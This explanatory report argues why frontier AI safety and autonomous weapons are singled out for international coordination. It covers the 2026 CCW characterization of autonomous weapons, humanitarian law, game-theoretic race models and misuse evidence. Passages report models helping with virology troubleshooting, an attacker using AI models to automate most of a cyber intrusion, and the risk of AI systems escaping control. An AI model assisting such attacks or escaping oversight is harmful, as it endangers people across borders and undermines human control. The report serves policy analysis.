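# Why frontier AI safety and autonomous weapons are singled out for international coordination

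## What the two issues are, and what coordination between states can mean

Frontier AI safety and autonomous weapons are the two areas of artificial intelligence in which governments, researchers and campaigners most often call for agreement between states. National legislatures and regulators deal with most other uses of AI, such as hiring software, credit scoring and medical devices. Frontier AI safety concerns the harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause if people misuse them or fail to control them. The debate on autonomous weapons concerns machines that select and attack targets without a person making the final choice. Coordination between states can mean anything from a joint scientific report to a treaty with inspectors, and people who agree that states should coordinate often have different arrangements in mind.

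### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems developers build on them. Unlike software that does one job, such as reading X-rays, a general-purpose model can both write a program and summarise a contract. Once a developer connects it to other software, it can also carry out long tasks on a computer by itself.

The definition is relative, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now. Any rule about frontier models therefore needs a way to determine which models count, and legislators have mostly used the amount of calculation that went into training. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. California's legislators set a threshold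 of 10²⁶, ten times higher. Such thresholds are easy to apply but measure ability only indirectly, since better training methods produce the same ability with less calculation. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 instead defined the frontier by ability, including general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day and narrower systems with comparably dangerous capabilities.

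A few companies build these models, mostly in the United States and China. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Few others can afford to train a frontier model, because it takes very large data centres full of specialised chips (together called "compute"). Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish the trained parameters of their models. Anyone in any country can then download, run and modify these "open-weight" models.

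### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Diplomats often call it a "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS. National and institutional definitions differ slightly. Those of the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) mention only selecting and engaging targets, not identifying them (Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

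The most widely backed description of autonomous weapons comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection defeats a proposal. Its Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all the parties, has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 and on 4 September 2026 adopted a report containing an agreed characterization. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, examines it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Paragraph 25 of the report describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without "intervention by a human being operating the system", and the engagement must be of a kind that results in loss of life.

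The word "capable" strongly affects which systems are covered. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record shortly before the adoption the understanding that the word refers to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Delegations had proposed wording based on purpose or primary function, but the group did not take it up. A system is also still covered if a commander uses it only to destroy equipment.

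The phrase "operating together" is newer and less settled. Earlier drafts had "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a part belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that feeds data to a missile battery would not be part of the system, because the battery can fire without it. The chair told delegations that the new phrase means the same thing. Sari doubts this, because in a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the parts that find, confirm and strike a target can change from one attack to the next. Under the looser phrase, nobody may be able to list in advance what the "system" consists of.

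### From the landmine to the drone that loses its link

Weapons that act without a command at the moment of attack have existed for a long time. Once a soldier has laid a landmine, nobody decides when it goes off, so TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (2025) counts mines among existing autonomous weapons. But a mine has almost no ability to tell one target from another. Enough weight on the plate sets it off, whether a soldier or a child steps on it. This puts mines at the bottom of a scale that measures how much of the targeting a machine does. States regulate them under separate treaties.

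The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles. It has been in service since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. It searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has hit, with no input from an operator during the engagement. Read literally, paragraph 25 covers Phalanx because the gun can shoot down a crewed aircraft. Phalanx still causes little controversy, because such systems have so far engaged missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, delegations expressly left room to exclude certain types of system later.

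Loitering munitions search for their targets. *Target Selection by Machines* (Sari, Lieber Institute, 2026) describes the Israeli-made Harpy, which operators can launch into an area without anyone knowing where the targets are. It circles, detects radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, it breaks off the attack. People decided that hostile radars were fair targets, compiled the library and set how close a match must be, but the munition selects which radar to hit and when.

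A drone that completes its attack after losing its radio link is harder to classify. Armies want this ability because jamming can cut the link between drone and pilot, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes operating where communications are degraded or denied as the expected military use of autonomous weapons. If the pilot marks a particular tank on the screen and the link fails a few seconds before impact, the drone's software can use the stored image of that tank to steer into it. This drone falls outside the CCW characterization, which excludes attacks on a specific target or "specific group of targets" chosen by people. If the pilot instead tells the drone to hit any tank in the valley, the drone has to find one itself and so falls within the characterization. The airframe and much of the software may be identical in both cases.

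Delegations argued over this exclusion on 31 August 2026, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ireland called it a loophole because the longer a weapon flies after its operator has chosen a target, the less the operator's assessment is worth. Bangladesh and others preferred "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to pick each one. The chair kept his own wording but recorded that a weapon is not excluded from the characterization if its operator picks only a category of targets and the machine chooses within it. A bill in the US Congress has a broader definition, under which a weapon need perform only one of three steps, identifying, selecting or engaging, with no operator intervening or in contact with it. On its face, that would include the drone that flies its last few seconds alone.

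### The rules of war that apply

International humanitarian law limits how wars are fought, no matter who started them. The debate on autonomous weapons centers on four of its rules. States wrote all four into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977.

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former.
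- **Proportionality.** Even against a lawful target, nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precaution.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm down.
- **Legal review.** Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

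The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol. The duty to verify targets still binds them as customary law, but it is debatable whether some of the other duties do. When Turkey accepted the September 2026 report, it put on record that "must" in the text bound each state only to its existing obligations.

Autonomy causes the most legal trouble in the duty to verify targets. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information about the target, judging how reliable that information is, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't help if the sensor has found a civilian van. A person who picks the target can finish all four tasks before launch. With the Harpy, people do the legal classification beforehand and the munition does the other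 three tasks in the air.

The ICRC holds that people must make legal judgements themselves and may not delegate them to a machine. Since no person intervenes after activation, users must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make within its area and period of operation will be lawful. Such a judgement could be realistic only under tight limits on targets, area and duration, which the ICRC proposes. Sari objects that at activation there is no particular target yet to verify. He concludes that the duty must continue after launch, with the machine performing part of it on behalf of people who remain answerable. He also argues that the ICRC's premise, taken strictly, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw.

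Sari's objection is strong for verification, where a machine can do tasks such as matching a signal against a library. It is weaker for proportionality. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires knowing what is around the target and putting a value on it, which Sari accepts is widely thought to be beyond current systems. He suggests either programming the weapon to break off whenever it would have to make such a judgement, which would make it considerably less useful, or returning the decision to a person, which would give up the speed that made autonomy attractive.

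Legal review is weak for a different reason: each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Software also changes after the review, and in the December 2025 draft the expert group asked for a new check whenever a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Paragraph 25 is also worded broadly. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that if a sensor counts as part of a weapon system merely because it could send data to one, states may have to review equipment that nobody has thought of as a weapon.

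### Forms of coordination

States have coordinated over other technologies in many ways. The table orders these from weakest to strongest, roughly by how much freedom of action a state gives up.

| Form | What states take on | Example from another technology |
|---|---|---|
| Shared science | A joint assessment of the evidence, with no duty to act on it | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, which assesses research on emissions from fossil fuels and other sources |
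| Incident notification | Prompt warning to others when something goes wrong | The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, adopted five months after Chernobyl |
| Common standards | The same technical rules at home, or notice of any departure from them | The International Civil Aviation Organization's standards for aircraft and crews |
| Political declaration | A public promise without legal force | The Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles, 2002 |
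| Treaty | Legal duties, with no inspectorate to check on them | The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
| Treaty with inspections | Legal duties, and access for outside inspectors | The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |

Greater legal force does not always mean stricter rules. The nuclear notification rules are a treaty, yet they don't stop any state from building a reactor. Aviation standards can constrain states more than a more formal declaration does, because a country that ignores them may find its airlines shut out of foreign airports. The last two rows differ widely. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international inspectorate in The Hague visits declared sites, and it confirmed in 2023 that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed.

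In diplomacy, a "legally binding instrument" is a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties for the states that join it, and the main dispute is often whether to have one. The CCW group's mandate was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which let states agree on content while they disagreed on form. Turkey joined the consensus but insisted that the work should not become the basis of a binding treaty. Days later, at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol on the same elements.

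### How the two issues reached diplomats, and where they meet

Diplomats took up autonomous weapons through humanitarian disarmament, an approach that starts from the harm weapons do to people rather than from the military balance. It had already produced treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a UN special rapporteur reported on the subject, and the CCW's parties agreed to take it up. In November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), they agreed to start drafting an instrument. Frontier AI reached diplomats separately, ten years after autonomous weapons, when the British government invited governments, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. There,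 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union.

Autonomous weapons are a use of AI, while frontier AI is a class of models. States could ban autonomous weapons without restricting any frontier model, or strictly control frontier models without affecting the Harpy, which relies on a library of radar signals rather than frontier AI. The two issues overlap when a frontier model runs inside a weapon, for instance to interpret what a drone's camera sees and choose what to strike. Anthropic and the US military came into dispute partly over the use of Anthropic's models in such weapons. A model can also work outside the weapon, recommending targets to the people who order strikes, as AI systems have reportedly done for Israel in Gaza. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judged that the CCW group's draft characterization would not cover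 such decision-support tools. On Sari's reading of "operating together", the final characterization might cover some of them when they supply information to an autonomous weapon.

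## How to tell whether an AI problem needs international rules

International agreements are slow to negotiate and limit what governments can do afterwards, so it makes sense to ask whether national governments could handle a given AI problem on their own. To help answer this, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, name four factors that give states a reason to act together and apply them to nine areas of AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the Bletchley meeting, uses the same four factors.

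### The four factors

Cross-border externalities are harms or benefits that one country's actions cause for people in other countries. A government answers to its own citizens, so it has little reason to spend money preventing harm abroad. If criminals use a model built in California to defraud pensioners in Portugal, the pensioners have no vote in California. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) traces the growth of international AI initiatives partly to such externalities and partly to the cross-border nature of AI development itself.

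Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a country with weaker rules to avoid stricter ones. *AI regulation*, an article on competition between regulators, models it as a game in three steps. A government decides whether to restrict conduct that it thinks harms its citizens. Companies then either adapt their products or try to get around the rules from elsewhere. Finally, the government either tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. A government with a large enough market can extend its rules without help from other countries. The EU's data protection law applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and many have found it cheaper to follow the European rules everywhere than to run two systems. Lawyers call this the "Brussels effect". It depends on the company wanting to sell in Europe, and someone who posts an open-weight model online for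 free may have no European business to lose.

Governance capacity is uneven because many governments lack the technical staff or the legal powers to supervise AI. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, examine one much-discussed tool, supervising AI through the data centres that run it, which is available mainly to states with such data centres on their territory. The law is uneven too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions with monitoring, and incident reporting. Only the EU has binding general AI law in all four, while Japan and Kenya have guidance but no binding law in any of them. This is only indirect evidence about capacity, since Japan could surely write binding rules if it wanted to.

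Interoperability is the ability of different countries' rules to work together. When national standards are incompatible, markets fragment and safety measures may work less well. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) gives the example of a system that counts as low risk in one country and high risk in another. Its developer has to pay for two assessments and still can't be sure of complying. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that developers may be unwilling to export to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable, which would leave people there without the technology.

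### Nine areas of policy

Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits from international action in five areas: oversight of compute providers (companies that rent out data-centre capacity), content provenance (marking and tracing AI-generated material), model evaluations, incident monitoring, and risk management protocols. They find lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, data provenance (records of where training data came from), chip distribution, and bias mitigation. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the partner organisations, assigns these four to national governments or to lighter international arrangements.

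Compute providers score highly because cloud companies rent chips to customers in other countries. If American providers had to check who was training a large model and why, a customer who disliked the check could rent from a provider in a country that did not require one. The rule would then drive business abroad without reducing the risk. Governments without large data centres can't make such a rule themselves, so they depend on the states where the data centres are located.

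Incident monitoring scores highly because the same few models are used around the world. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models now underpin applications in health care, finance and education, and one vulnerability can cause failures in all of them at once. If a hospital in Brazil runs into the fault early, a bank in Poland needs to know about it. Governments don't have to respond jointly to every incident, and Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose thresholds for identifying the ones that countries can only contain or mitigate together.

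Data privacy is different because a violation mostly harms the person whose data it was, and that person usually lives under a government with the power to act. Countries also want different things. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) contrasts the African Union, which asserts sovereignty over data to prevent "digital colonialism", with the Pacific trade forum APEC, which promotes the free flow of data, and describes both positions as rational responses to different economies. *AI Governance Day*, a publication of the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, does list privacy among the matters that states might regulate internationally, alongside AI in warfare. But the part of privacy that crosses borders is mainly a problem of making national rules work together, and pairs of countries can solve it by recognising each other's rules.

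Bias is even more local. If a hiring tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men, the harm falls on applicants in the country where the employer recruits, and the employer must obey that country's discrimination law wherever it bought the software. Countries also protect different groups. Caste, for example, matters in India but hardly comes up in Brazil. The Bennett School reports that the EU relies on legal compliance to reduce bias, while the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN uses voluntary standards and notices to users. It argues that these approaches can achieve similar outcomes, though voluntary standards may not work as well. If they don't, the people harmed can at least complain to their own governments.

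None of the nine areas is a military use, so Dennis and colleagues give no rating for autonomous weapons. The most wide-ranging AI regulations also exclude military and related uses, according to the Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025). The framework supports international action on frontier AI fairly directly, since most of the five strong areas are things a regulator would do to supervise a frontier developer. Readers would have to apply the factors to autonomous weapons themselves.

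The four factors leave out how severe the harm is. Spam email would score high on all of them: it crosses borders, comes from countries with lax enforcement, overwhelms governments with few technical staff, and is easier to block with common standards. Yet nobody proposes a treaty with inspections to stop it. The factors help show whether countries would gain from acting together, but how much they should be willing to give up for it depends on how bad the harm could be.

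### What coordination costs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the drawbacks of international coordination alongside its benefits. Coordination constrains national sovereignty and makes it harder for governments to adapt rules to their own institutions and culture. It also reduces experimentation, so legislators have fewer chances to learn from different rules tried in different places. The EU and California, for instance, have set different training thresholds, and in a few years it may be clear which one covered the right models. A single global threshold would prevent that comparison.

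Negotiations can drag on when countries have different priorities. The CCW's expert group took nine years to agree on what autonomous weapons are. Delay is especially harmful for frontier AI, because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month. A treaty that took five years to negotiate could regulate a kind of model that nobody builds any more.

Common rules can also favour those who write them. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* supports shared technical standards but acknowledges that they may entrench large companies and shut out firms from poorer countries because these firms can't afford the paperwork. It proposes open standards that are cheap to apply, and help for those who must apply them.

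These burdens grow with the strength of the arrangement, so a modest problem can justify a joint scientific report without justifying a treaty with inspections.

### How many countries have to take part

Some international problems improve a little with each country that joins in, while others stay unsolved until every country does. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, uses this distinction in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) to sort global public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who did not help pay for them.

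Slowing climate change depends on total effort. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a country that stays out weakens the result without ruining it. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest participant, because every country had to keep guarding against the virus as long as it circulated anywhere. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, because if one country succeeds, the rest of the world is safe too.

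Frontier AI safety includes both best-effort and weakest-link problems. Research into making models safe is mostly a best-effort problem, because once one laboratory publishes a reliable method, everybody can use it. States hardly need a treaty for that, though they might share the cost. Keeping a dangerous ability away from criminals is a weakest-link problem, because one open-weight release is enough to spread it. Only the few countries where someone can build such a model matter here. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 64.5% of the 2024 models that the research organisation Epoch AI counted as notable came from the United States and 24.2% from China. An agreement between those two governments could therefore cover most of the problem for now, but it would cover less as training a model of a given ability became cheaper.

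Protecting civilians from autonomous weapons depends largely on total effort. An army that tightly controls its machines spares civilians in its own wars, even if other armies don't control theirs. A treaty without the major powers would still do some good, though much less than one that included them. Keeping the weapons away from armed groups is closer to a weakest-link problem, since one careless exporter can supply many such groups.

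Barrett also discusses mutual restraint, his term for goods that consist of states refraining from something. Mutual restraint is a large part of both issues. Whether states will hold back depends on what each gains by going ahead while the other waits.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states can each either restrain the development of a powerful technology or race to have it first. If both restrain, the outcome is worth 6 to each. A state that races alone gets 10, and the one left behind gets 0. If both race, they spend heavily and end up level, which is worth 3 to each. Racing also brings a risk of a disaster that would reduce the value to each state by 100, whichever of them caused it. The overall value of an outcome is its original value minus 100 times the probability of disaster, so a 2% risk takes off 2.

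The table shows the sums for one of the states. In the low-risk case, one racer brings a 2% risk of disaster and two racers bring 4%. In the higher-risk case, the figures are 5% and 7%.

| Outcome for one state | Before the risk of disaster | Low risk (2% and 4%) | Higher risk (5% and 7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 10 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| It restrains while the other races | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
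| Both race | 3 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 7 = −4 |

At low risk, racing is always the better choice. If the other state holds back, racing earns a state 8 instead of 6. If the other state races, racing earns it −1 instead of −2. Both states therefore race and get −1 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

At higher risk, a state whose rival restrains does better to restrain too, getting 6 instead of 5. If the rival races, the state still does better to race, getting −4 instead of −5. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, in which both states restrain or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

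The switch comes when a single racer's risk passes 4%, because racing alone is then worth less than 6. If a second racer adds more than three percentage points of risk, racing no longer makes sense even against a rival that races. For instance, if the risk is 5% with one racer and 9% with two, joining the race would bring −6 and staying out −5, so no agreement would be necessary. These numbers are only illustrative. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses similar tables to set out and dispute the view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, and warns readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs.

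The two games call for different agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that expects the other to keep its promise gains 2 by breaking its own, so the agreement has to remove that gain. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat, the penalty has to be greater than 4. When the same choice repeats every year, the threat of a race can be enough of a penalty, because a state that cheats gets 8 once and −1 every year afterwards, instead of 6 every year. This fails if the first race decides the outcome permanently, as some people expect a large lead in frontier AI would.

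A reward may work where penalties don't. *IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a bargain in which states share part of a technology in return for restraint on its most dangerous uses. Such a bargain can hold even when states can't verify that others are complying, and sometimes when simply paying off the lagging state would fail. Whether it holds depends heavily on how far ahead the leader is, and in some conditions the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

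In the assurance game, a state gains nothing by cheating on a partner that restrains, so each state needs only enough confidence that the other will restrain. Let *q* be the probability that the other state restrains. Restraint is then worth 6*q* − 5(1 − *q*), or 11*q* − 5, and racing is worth 5*q* − 4(1 − *q*), or 9*q* − 4, so restraint is better when *q* is above one half. If the risks rise to 6% and 8%, one chance in three is enough. A public declaration with some openness about what each side is doing might provide that confidence, but in the prisoner's dilemma it would be close to worthless.

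But both states have to believe in the higher risk. Suppose one thinks the risks are 5% and 7%, while its rival thinks they are 2% and 4%. The rival will race whatever the other does. The worried state can predict this, and its best response is to race too, so one sceptical government is enough to start a race that the other wants to avoid. This is a reason to take joint scientific assessments seriously even though they aren't binding, because they may bring the two estimates closer together.

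*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result in its model of a race to artificial general intelligence, where the players go ahead however large the shared catastrophe would be. The two-state game suggests one possible reason. If a second racer adds nothing to the risk, a state whose rival is already racing faces the same probability of disaster whatever it does. Its decision then depends only on the loss from coming second, not on the size of the disaster.

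### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

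A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But one time in *n* the team would have won anyway, and then it runs a slightly higher risk of disaster. Teams settle on the safety level where the gain and loss balance, *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or on full safety if that figure is above 1. With *μ* and the enmity *e* both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve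 their enmity, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with full enmity and *μ* at 2, so that talent counts for more than cutting corners, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own and about 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has reason to take chances. *Information Hazards in AI Races* revisits this result and finds that news about rivals can raise or lower the risk, since competitors who learn that they are far apart may compete less. Inspections therefore need some care. A state in an assurance game has to know whether its rival is restraining itself, but an inspector sent to check may well also learn how capable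 the rival is, which is the dangerous knowledge in the racing model.

The outcome resembles the low-risk case of the two-state game. The teams would all do better at full safety, with the same chances of winning and no disaster, but none will choose it alone. The main difference is how bad a disaster is. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same payoff, 0, in a disaster. A team with full enmity also gets 0 if its rival wins, so a disaster is no worse for it than a defeat. In the two-state game, the loss from a disaster is ten times the largest prize, so states can be better off holding back once the risk is high enough.

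Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build this possibility into a model of two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of experts, and the catastrophe may cost more than victory is worth. Depending on the size of that cost and the gap between the states, four situations can arise:

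- In "Safe Harmony", both states pause of their own accord.
- In "Preemption", both race. This includes the prisoner's dilemma and is most likely when the two are nearly level.
- In "Trust", both would pause if each could count on the other, as in the assurance game.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Subversion can't arise in the two-state game above, where the states are equals. Between unequal states, subversion would be awkward for negotiators, because reassuring the lagging state achieves nothing when that state has the reason to cheat.

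Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest if governments think loss of control would be harmful enough, though they accept that the scope for one currently looks limited. They expect that scope to grow, citing open letters by researchers and polls of the public, but these are weak evidence of how governments, which would make the decision, judge the harm. Two of the team's seven members are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is safe. That doesn't affect the mathematics, but the conclusion depends a good deal on the choice of a 15% risk, and estimates of the risk differ widely.

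### Five problems compared

The table applies the four factors to frontier AI safety, autonomous weapons and three civilian problems. The ratings are this report's own, because Dennis and colleagues rated policy areas rather than problems like these. Several ratings could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Problem | Cross-border externalities | Regulatory arbitrage | Uneven governance capacity | Interoperability |
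|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI safety | High: a failure or misuse can harm people anywhere | High for releasing and renting models, lower for training, which needs huge data centres | High: few governments can test a frontier model | High: developers sell the same model in many countries |
| Autonomous weapons | High: the harm usually falls on people in another state | Low for armies, medium for manufacturers that export | High: few states can test such weapons thoroughly | Low between rivals, medium between allies that fight together |
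| Data privacy | Medium: data crosses borders, but most harm falls on a state's own residents | Medium: companies can move data, though some laws follow it | Medium | High, but pairs of countries can agree to recognise each other's rules |
| Bias in hiring | Low: the harm falls on local applicants | Low: employers must obey the law where they recruit | Medium: auditing the software takes expertise | Low to medium: suppliers sell the same tools abroad |
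| Self-driving cars | Low: crashes happen where the car drives | Low: a car must meet the rules of the roads it uses | Medium | High: manufacturers export, and a UN forum already sets common vehicle rules |

Frontier AI safety and autonomous weapons have the highest ratings for externalities and uneven capacity. A high score on one factor may call only for common technical standards, as with self-driving cars. A country can keep an unsafe car off its roads by refusing to register it, but it has no such defence against a pathogen designed abroad with a model's help or against another army's drones.

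Frontier AI safety and autonomous weapons differ most in arbitrage and interoperability. An AI developer can release a model from a country with looser rules, and a customer can rent chips there. An army can't escape its government's rules by moving abroad, and if those rules are weak, its government wants them that way. Common rules would also save frontier developers money, because they could use a single set of tests in every market. Almost no company would gain in this way from common limits on autonomous weapons. Allies need compatible rules when they fight together, but rivals don't sell each other weapons, so they have no product approvals to align. Diplomats working on autonomous weapons therefore lack the industry support available to those working on frontier AI.

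The externalities also differ in kind, although both are rated high. A frontier model that escaped control could harm the country that built it as much as any other, so that country's government has a selfish reason for caution. An autonomous weapon is meant to harm the other side, and most of the harm falls there. Without a shared disaster, the two-state game keeps its original payoffs of 6, 10, 3 and 0. Racing then gains 4 against a rival that restrains itself and 3 against one that races, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma with a stronger temptation to race than in the low-risk case. Some shared danger remains. For example, machines on both sides could turn a minor clash into a war that neither side wanted. The larger that danger, the closer autonomous weapons come to an assurance game.

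All of this assumes that states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. A small country with a large and hostile neighbour may see autonomous weapons as a substitute for the soldiers it doesn't have, and prefer that both sides have them. If a mutual race is worth 7 to such a country and mutual restraint 6, no inspector or penalty will make the bargain attractive. A government that expects frontier AI to be safe and enormously profitable would reason the same way about limits on frontier models.

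## The case for international agreement on frontier AI safety

A country that regulates its own AI developers well can still be harmed by a model built, released or misused in another country. Supporters of an international agreement on frontier AI base their case on this risk, and they expect harm from five sources: attacks carried out with a model's help, AI systems that escape control, open-weight releases that nobody can undo, theft of model weights, and competition that puts careful developers at a disadvantage.

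The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the fullest review of the evidence and drew on more than 100 experts. The published list of governments that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States. Its evidence predates December 2025, so the report's account of capabilities is better read as a lower bound on what today's models can do.

### Attacks launched from anywhere

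To start an epidemic deliberately, a person has to choose or design a pathogen, obtain the genetic material, grow the organism and release it. A general-purpose model helps mainly with the knowledge these steps require, for example by explaining a protocol or working out why a culture has died. The attacker, the model's developer and the company that synthesises the DNA may be in three countries, and an infectious disease can spread to all three.

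Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. To test whether such knowledge would help a novice, researchers run "uplift studies", in which some participants work with an AI model and others with the internet alone. Early studies found either no effect or a small one that was generally not statistically significant, but they had few participants and used weaker models. A later study, using models without the relevant safeguards, found that they helped substantially. Researchers often have to use harmless stand-in tasks, because work on a real weapon could break national law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

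Bengio and colleagues are confident that models can supply this information, but much less sure how much it raises the risk, since an attacker still needs equipment, controlled materials and practical skill.

Specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules have fewer safeguards than chatbots. In one survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the highest-performing tools was both risky and free to download. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

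Governments can also interrupt an attack at a later step by requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences. This requires no control over AI. But a buyer can order from a supplier in a country without such a rule, so screening also needs wide participation by countries.

Cyberattacks cross borders even more easily, because the attacker needs only a connection. Attackers look for a target, find a weakness in its software, write code to exploit it, and stay in the system long enough to steal or destroy something. AI models are best at finding weaknesses and writing code. In a competition organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for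 critical decisions. A researcher who tests AI models for these abilities wrote, in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, that frontier agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software.

Bengio and colleagues say there is strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI, but can't say whether it has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, because better detection could also explain the rise in recorded attacks. Defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws.

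It is hard to measure how many of these attacks are international. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites the EU's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024. Of these, 322, or about 3%, affected more than one EU country. This low share is weak evidence against joint action because the agency counted the victims' countries, and an attack on a single country can still come from abroad, where the victim's police have no powers.

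### Systems that escape control

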